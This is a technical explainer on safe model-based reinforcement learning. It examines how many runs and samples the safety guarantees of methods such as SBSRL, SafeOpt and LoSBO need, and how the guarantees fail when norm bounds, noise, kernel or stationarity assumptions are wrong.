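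With the constraint enforced on every network, the car earned more reward than it did under the initial policy, and Vignola and colleagues report that it remained safe throughout. The version that constrained the average had higher costs during training. The two versions differ only in how they combine the cost estimates, so the comparison supports enforcing the constraint on every network.

It is much weaker evidence of how often the method would fail. Three runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a method that fails in up to 63 per cent of runs. The published curves are averages over the three seeds, and an average below 15 can include a run above it. For example, costs of 0, 0 and 42 average 14. The budget also limits an expected cost, which one drive per episode estimates only noisily.

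### The simulated benchmarks

Vignola and colleagues could do more runs in simulation, where they used five tasks: driving to a goal, the race car, a humanoid, a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five sets of initial networks on one recorded data set and started five online runs from each set of networks, for a total of 25 runs per task.

They compared SBSRL with MBPO and with SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues. MBPO simulates with TS1 and takes no extra precautions against model errors. SOOPER starts with a prior policy known to be safe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over immediately.

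The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost of each step, as ActSafe's does, where $\sigma_n$ is the disagreement between the networks. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe if the model is calibrated and

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which future costs shrink per step and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum step cost and a bound on the kernel. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar C=1$, seven state coordinates, $\beta_N=8$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 29,000, which is as impractical as the value for ActSafe. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues vary $\lambda$ as a setting and find that larger values make the controller safer at some loss of performance.

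SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks and earned more reward than the safe baselines. MBPO exceeded the budget in some tasks. SBSRL and MBPO differ in several ways, so comparing SBSRL with the average-only version is more informative about the effect of the extra caution. SBSRL earned about the same reward as that version and satisfied the constraints consistently across all 25 runs.

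If the 25 runs of a task were independent, observing no failures would rule out a failure rate above 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the runs come from only five sets of initial networks. If safety depends mainly on the initial networks, the evidence is closer to that from five independent runs, no more than in the Gaussian process experiments. All five sets also learned from the same recorded data, so the runs don't test how the method would perform with a less informative data set. The policy that collected the data may have been unsafe, so the networks could have learned from recorded violations. A controller trained only on safe behaviour would have to extrapolate to predict the consequences of unsafe actions.

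### How many networks

Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks on the cart-pole task, with 25 seeds for each ensemble size. Five networks were enough to stay within the budget throughout learning. Larger ensembles stayed further below it and earned slightly less reward.

Taking the largest of several estimates should have this effect. If the cost estimates vary like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 1.54 for 10 networks and 1.87 for 20. Adding networks therefore tightens the constraint by smaller and smaller amounts.

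In effect, five networks add a safety margin of a little over one standard deviation of the predicted cost. The margin grows where the networks disagree and shrinks where they agree, which may be all these tasks required. It works even if no network is close to the true dynamics, so the sweep doesn't establish whether any was. The cart-pole also has only four state coordinates, and five networks may not be enough for a system with many more ways to fail.

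## The assumptions and what happens when they are wrong

Gaussian process samples have a safety theorem, which neural network ensembles lack, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. A controller can run on a false assumption for a long time without any sign of trouble. To prove safety, Vignola and colleagues assume that the process noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation, that the user knows a norm bound $B$ on the prior model's error, and that some initial policy is safe under every model the prior allows. They also assume that the kernel and the prior mean are Lipschitz continuous and that the information gain grows slowly, but only to prove that learning ends with a near-optimal policy. If these extra assumptions fail, the controller stays safe but may collect less reward or never stop exploring.

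### The norm bound

Setting $B$ too low causes the largest error in the sample count. Suppose there is one unknown function, the small-ball exponent is 3, and the user assumes $B=1$. The formula then requires 98 draws for a 95 per cent chance of a close model. If the true norm is 3, the formula guarantees only a 5 per cent chance that those 98 draws include a close model.

The later confidence bands are less sensitive than the initial band to an error in $B$, because $\beta_n$ adds $B$ to a larger term. In the earlier illustration, correcting $B$ from 1 to 3 raises $\beta_n$ only from 8.2 to 10.2, so a band computed with $B = 1$ may still contain the true dynamics. The initial band extends exactly $B$ prior standard deviations to each side of the prior mean. If $B$ is too low, clipping the samples to this band can move the sample that was close to the true dynamics away from them before the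 first episode.

Data can't supply the right value. Take a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and $k(z,z)=1$, and suppose that exact measurements at $z=0$ and $z=2$ both agree with the prior model. An error of zero everywhere fits these data and has norm 0. The function

$$g(z) = 5.06\,\left[k(z,1) - 0.534\,\big(k(z,0)+k(z,2)\big)\right]$$

fits them equally well, because it is zero at both inputs. But its norm is 3, and it reaches 1.78 at $z=1$. A user who assumed $B=1$ would conclude that the error there is at most 0.59.

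Exact measurements $y$ give a lower bound on the norm, since every function that passes through them has a norm of at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. In the example this bound is 0. Data can therefore show that a chosen $B$ is too low, but never that it is high enough. Any upper estimate requires an assumption about the function between the measurements.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examine the same problem in a related field in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes settings, such as those of a controller, by trying them out, but it may try only settings whose performance stays above a threshold. SafeOpt, the standard algorithm, accepts a setting if the lower edge of a Gaussian process confidence band is above the threshold. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation had replaced the theoretical width of the band with a rule of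 thumb, which voids the guarantee. Their list includes a 2019 paper by Torsten Koller and colleagues.

One remedy is a width that the program can compute from the data:

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\sigma_w^{-2}K_n\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The determinant replaces the maximum information gain, which assumes the most informative data possible. In the illustration, a maximum gain of 20 gave $\beta_n = 8.2$. If the collected data have a gain of only 5, the new formula gives 5.5. SafeOpt keeps its guarantees with such a width and performed well in the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, but it still requires $B$.

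In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently derive a norm bound from the usual engineering knowledge. In their experiments, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. They therefore propose the LoSBO algorithm, which bases safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise. Engineers can often get a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation. Suppose performance must stay above 10, a setting has a measured performance of 14, the noise is at most 1, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between settings. The true performance is at least 13, so every setting within a distance of 1.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses among the safe settings, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't cause a violation.

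For sampled dynamics models, a Lipschitz constant can only partly replace a norm. It gives a band around the data but not the probability that a random draw lands near the true dynamics, so calculating the number of samples still requires a norm.

### The kernel and the domain

A norm bound is meaningful only for a particular kernel. The bell-shaped error $e^{-z^2/2}$ has norm 1 under a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1. With a length-scale of 1.4 its norm is 1.9, and from $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ upwards it is infinite, so no value of $B$ is valid. A length-scale that is too short is less dangerous. At 0.5 the norm is 1.2, and the main drawback is that more samples are needed, because draws with a short length-scale are less likely to stay close to any given function.

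Users normally fit the length-scale to the data, which introduces another source of error. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) replaces the single fitted value with a confidence region for the kernel's parameters and derives error bounds that allow for this uncertainty, without requiring the user to specify limits for the parameters in advance. In regression benchmarks, these bounds did better than those from standard and fully Bayesian Gaussian processes. The method covers common stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs, but the user still has to choose the right kernel family.

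Changing the length-scale does not help if the true dynamics jump, because draws from the usual kernels are continuous. A continuous function must be wrong by at least half the height of the jump on one side of it. If the race car loses 2 metres per second the moment it touches a tyre, every sampled model is wrong by at least 1 metre per second for some state near the contact. If the tolerance $\zeta$ is less than 1 metre per second, the probability that a draw is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics is zero, so no number of samples is enough.

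The bounded feature map keeps the sample count finite on an unbounded domain, but it also excludes errors that keep growing with the state. If $k(z,z)=1$ everywhere, a norm bound of 1 implies that the prior model is never wrong by more than 1. If the prior model multiplies a state by 0.9 at each step and the true factor is 1, the error is a tenth of the state, so it exceeds 1 once the state exceeds 10.

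The user can put such growth into the prior mean, which has no limit of this kind, or confine the proof to a region that the system very rarely leaves. With the second option, the user has to add the possible cost of leaving the region, at most $TC_{\max}$ times the probability of leaving it, to the safety margin.

### The noise

The cost guarantee can be undermined by an assumed noise level $\sigma_w$ that is either too low or too high. If it is too low, the regression gives its measurements too much weight and the confidence bands become too narrow. If it is too high, the safety margin becomes too small because $\sigma_w$ is in its denominator. A cautious user could use a high estimate for the bands and a low one for the margin.

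But the controller also simulates each sampled model with noise, and the comparison with the real system assumes that the model and the system have the same noise. In the earlier example with four coordinates, a tolerance of 0.001 caused a mismatch of 0.8 per cent between the true and simulated distributions of the next state. A 1 per cent error in the noise level causes a mismatch of about 1.1 per cent on its own. Estimating the noise level to within 1 per cent takes about 5,000 independent measurements of the noise, and any error in the model's predictions distorts the estimate.

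The noise must also be independent across coordinates. The margin depends on this, but the confidence bands don't, because they account for the possible failure of each coordinate separately. Suppose two coordinates each have noise of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.99. Their difference then has far less noise than it would if the noise were independent, so the margin must be ten times as large. If an unknown part of the dynamics acts on a coordinate with no noise, the proof gives no finite margin. The true dynamics may link the coordinates in any way, since the theorem requires only a norm bound for each.

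If the noise isn't Gaussian but its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the safety margin can rest on Lipschitz continuity instead, but this can make the margin grow much faster with the length of the episode. For example, if the system under its policy amplifies deviations by a factor of 1.1 per step, lengthening the episode from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the Lipschitz-based margin by about 120, compared with 4 for the Gaussian margin.

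The guarantee for state constraints in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* requires a limit $\bar w$ on the noise. A single disturbance above that limit can permanently remove accurate models. In the pendulum task, the controller removes a model if its one-step prediction is wrong by more than 0.0021. A disturbance of 0.005 would remove every model within the tolerance of 0.002, because errors that small could not offset enough of it. The only models left would be those with larger errors that happened to offset the disturbance.

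For Gaussian noise, a user can choose a limit that the noise probably won't exceed during a run of known length. This limit rises slowly with the length of the run. At 60 steps per second with one noisy coordinate, a limit of 4.7 standard deviations leaves a 1 per cent chance of a larger disturbance within one minute, and a limit of 5.5 leaves the same chance within an hour.

The Lipschitz constant $L$, which sets how fast the balls around the simulated states grow, has to hold for the true dynamics. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* calculated it from the slopes of sampled models in its experiments. A norm bound $B$ gives a more rigorous value. For a squared exponential kernel with $k(z,z)=1$ and length-scale $\ell$, the unknown function can't be steeper than $B/\ell$, but this limit isn't guaranteed to hold if $B$ is too low.

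### The initial safe policy

The initial policy must keep its slack $\Delta$ under every function in the initial band, which is the same kind of worst-case problem that sampling was meant to avoid.

Checking the policy on the $M$ samples is not enough, because clipping later changes them. Suppose one sampled car pulls so hard to the right that it clears the tyres on the far side. After clipping, it pulls less and hits them. A policy that was safe on all samples in the first episode can therefore fail in the second. A policy that is safe under every function in the band remains safe on the samples however clipping changes them.

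A weaker condition is enough for safety alone. If a policy passes the tightened test on all $M$ samples once and the theorem's other assumptions hold, it is safe on the real system with the stated probability. The true dynamics are fixed, so the policy remains safe, and the controller could keep running it even after it fails a later test. This holds only with the full number of samples from the formula. The optimality proof also requires an initial policy that still passes at the end of learning.

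The predictive controller in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* only removes models and never alters them, so it doesn't need the check over the whole band. It needs only a feasible first plan and a terminal set that is safe for the sampled models. In the pendulum experiment, the terminal controller came from linear approximations of 100 posterior draws near the upright position.

The check over the whole band can reject even a policy that does nothing. Suppose the prior standard deviation for the car's position is 1 centimetre and $B=1$. Under some function in the band, a parked car then moves 1 centimetre at every step. At 60 steps per second, it would hit a tyre half a metre away within a second. The user can prevent this by choosing a kernel with a smaller variance where the prior model is reliable, for example at zero speed and zero throttle.

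Vignola and colleagues suggest using recorded data or a simulator to obtain a good enough prior model and a safe policy, with $B$ covering the remaining mismatch. The recorded cart-pole data serve this purpose. They say the assumption holds only approximately on the race car, and collecting the data there required a policy that was already safe.

A simulator avoids the risk of collecting data on the real machine, but its mismatch with the real machine still has to be measured on that machine, and measurements give only a lower bound on the norm. A policy that passes thousands of simulated tests can still fail if the real system differs from the simulator in a way that the assumed $B$ excludes.

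### Systems that change

The proof requires the function $f^*$ to stay the same from the first measurement to the last episode. In the earlier example with four coordinates, a shift of 0.001 in the true next state would require a margin as large as the highest possible cost. Even slight wear can therefore invalidate the formal guarantee, although a system that corrects its own errors may remain safe in practice.

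Old data make the problem worse. Suppose the true value at some input is 0 for the first 50 measurements, and wear changes it to 0.2 for the next 50. With noise of 0.1, the posterior has a mean close to 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. For $\beta_n=8.2$, the band runs from about 0.018 to 0.182, so it contains neither true value. Clipping would move a sample with the correct new value of 0.2 down to 0.182.

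If the dynamics change over time, the user can discard old data, but then the uncertainty rises again and the guarantee has to be re-established. The user can instead make time an input to the unknown function, so that the changing dynamics become one fixed function of state, action and time. But the domain then grows with every hour of operation, which increases the number of samples, and today's measurements reduce the uncertainty about next month's dynamics only slightly.

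*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) adds a check that runs during operation. A quadrotor learns to follow a vertical path near the ground, and a safety controller takes over when it reaches the edge of a computed safe region. A Gaussian process supplies bounds on the unknown disturbance at each state. When someone switches on a fan, the measured disturbance no longer matches these bounds. The check then makes the quadrotor retreat from the uncertain region, whereas without the check it can hit the ground.

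For a disturbance that depends only on the state, Fisac and colleagues also calculate how long valid bounds remain valid. If the disturbance lies a distance $\rho$ inside its bounds, they hold for at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{\rho}{(L_d+L_D)\,C_f},$$

where $L_d$ and $L_D$ limit how fast the disturbance and its bounds vary from state to state, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state changes. With $\rho=0.5$, $L_d+L_D=1$ and $C_f=2$, this is a quarter of a second. A fan that starts suddenly breaks the premise, because the same state now has a different disturbance. The check can detect this only after the fan has begun to act, so the vehicle needs enough height to retreat.

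### Delays and hidden states

The equation $x_{t+1}=f^*(x_t,a_t)+w_t$ also requires the measured state to contain everything that matters for the next step. Suppose a steering command takes two steps to reach the wheels. The same measured state and action can then lead to a left turn or a right turn, depending on an earlier command. No function of the current state and action describes this system, so no sampled model can be close to it. The regression treats the difference between the two turns as noise, but it isn't random, and a policy can cause it repeatedly.

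The window of recent states and actions that Vignola and colleagues use for the race car can solve this if it includes the command now reaching the wheels, because the next state is then again a function of the inputs. At 60 steps per second, though, the window covers only about 0.08 seconds, so it can account for a short delay but not for a battery that loses power over ten minutes. Lengthening the window adds nine inputs per step, which raises the sample count.

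Measurement errors also violate the assumption that the noise is independent from step to step. If one reading places the car 1 centimetre too far forward, the car appears to jump forward at one step and back at the next, and the same error causes both jumps. Filtering the measurements can make these apparent disturbances smaller, but the filter has its own state, which the model must then include.

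### What a user can check

The simplest check is to set some transitions aside and count how many of the next states fall inside the confidence band, after widening it for the noise. If all of 100 independent test cases fall inside, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 3 per cent of similar cases fall outside. But the theorem holds only if the band is valid everywhere, and as the car learns, it goes to places where the test data are scarce. As with the neural networks, withholding a whole region is a harder test. When the prediction errors are put in time order, long runs with the same sign suggest a hidden state or a delay, and a slow trend suggests wear.

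Wrong assumptions sometimes cause contradictions that show up without any test data. If the bands from two episodes don't overlap at some input, the true function can't have been inside both. If the predictive controller removes all its models, either none of them was within the tolerance or the noise exceeded its limit. For noise-free data, the constant $C_D$ in the sample count can't be negative if $B$ is valid, so a negative value shows that $B$ is too low. In each case, the controller should stop relying on its certificates and switch to a backup policy. But an assumption can be wrong without causing any of these contradictions, as with the function with norm 3 in the earlier example, which agrees with both measurements.

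A user who is unsure about $B$ can double it, draw the larger number of samples this requires and check whether the policy still passes. With one unknown function and a small-ball exponent of 3, going from $B=1$ to $B=2$ raises the number of draws from 98 to 443. With seven unknown functions, the number rises from $1.3\times10^{11}$ to $4.8\times10^{15}$, so the test is realistic only for small problems. A policy that passes is protected if the original $B$ was too small by up to a factor of two. The test does not detect larger errors, so a policy checked at $B=2$ can pass even if the true norm is 5.

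Drawing more samples with the same $B$ helps check whether the current samples cover the range of behaviour that the prior allows. They don't yet cover it if the highest cost return keeps rising as the number of samples grows. If the highest cost return levels off, further draws would probably change little. But all the draws come from the same kernel and prior mean, so ten times as many will still miss anything that the kernel and mean exclude, such as the jump in speed at a tyre.
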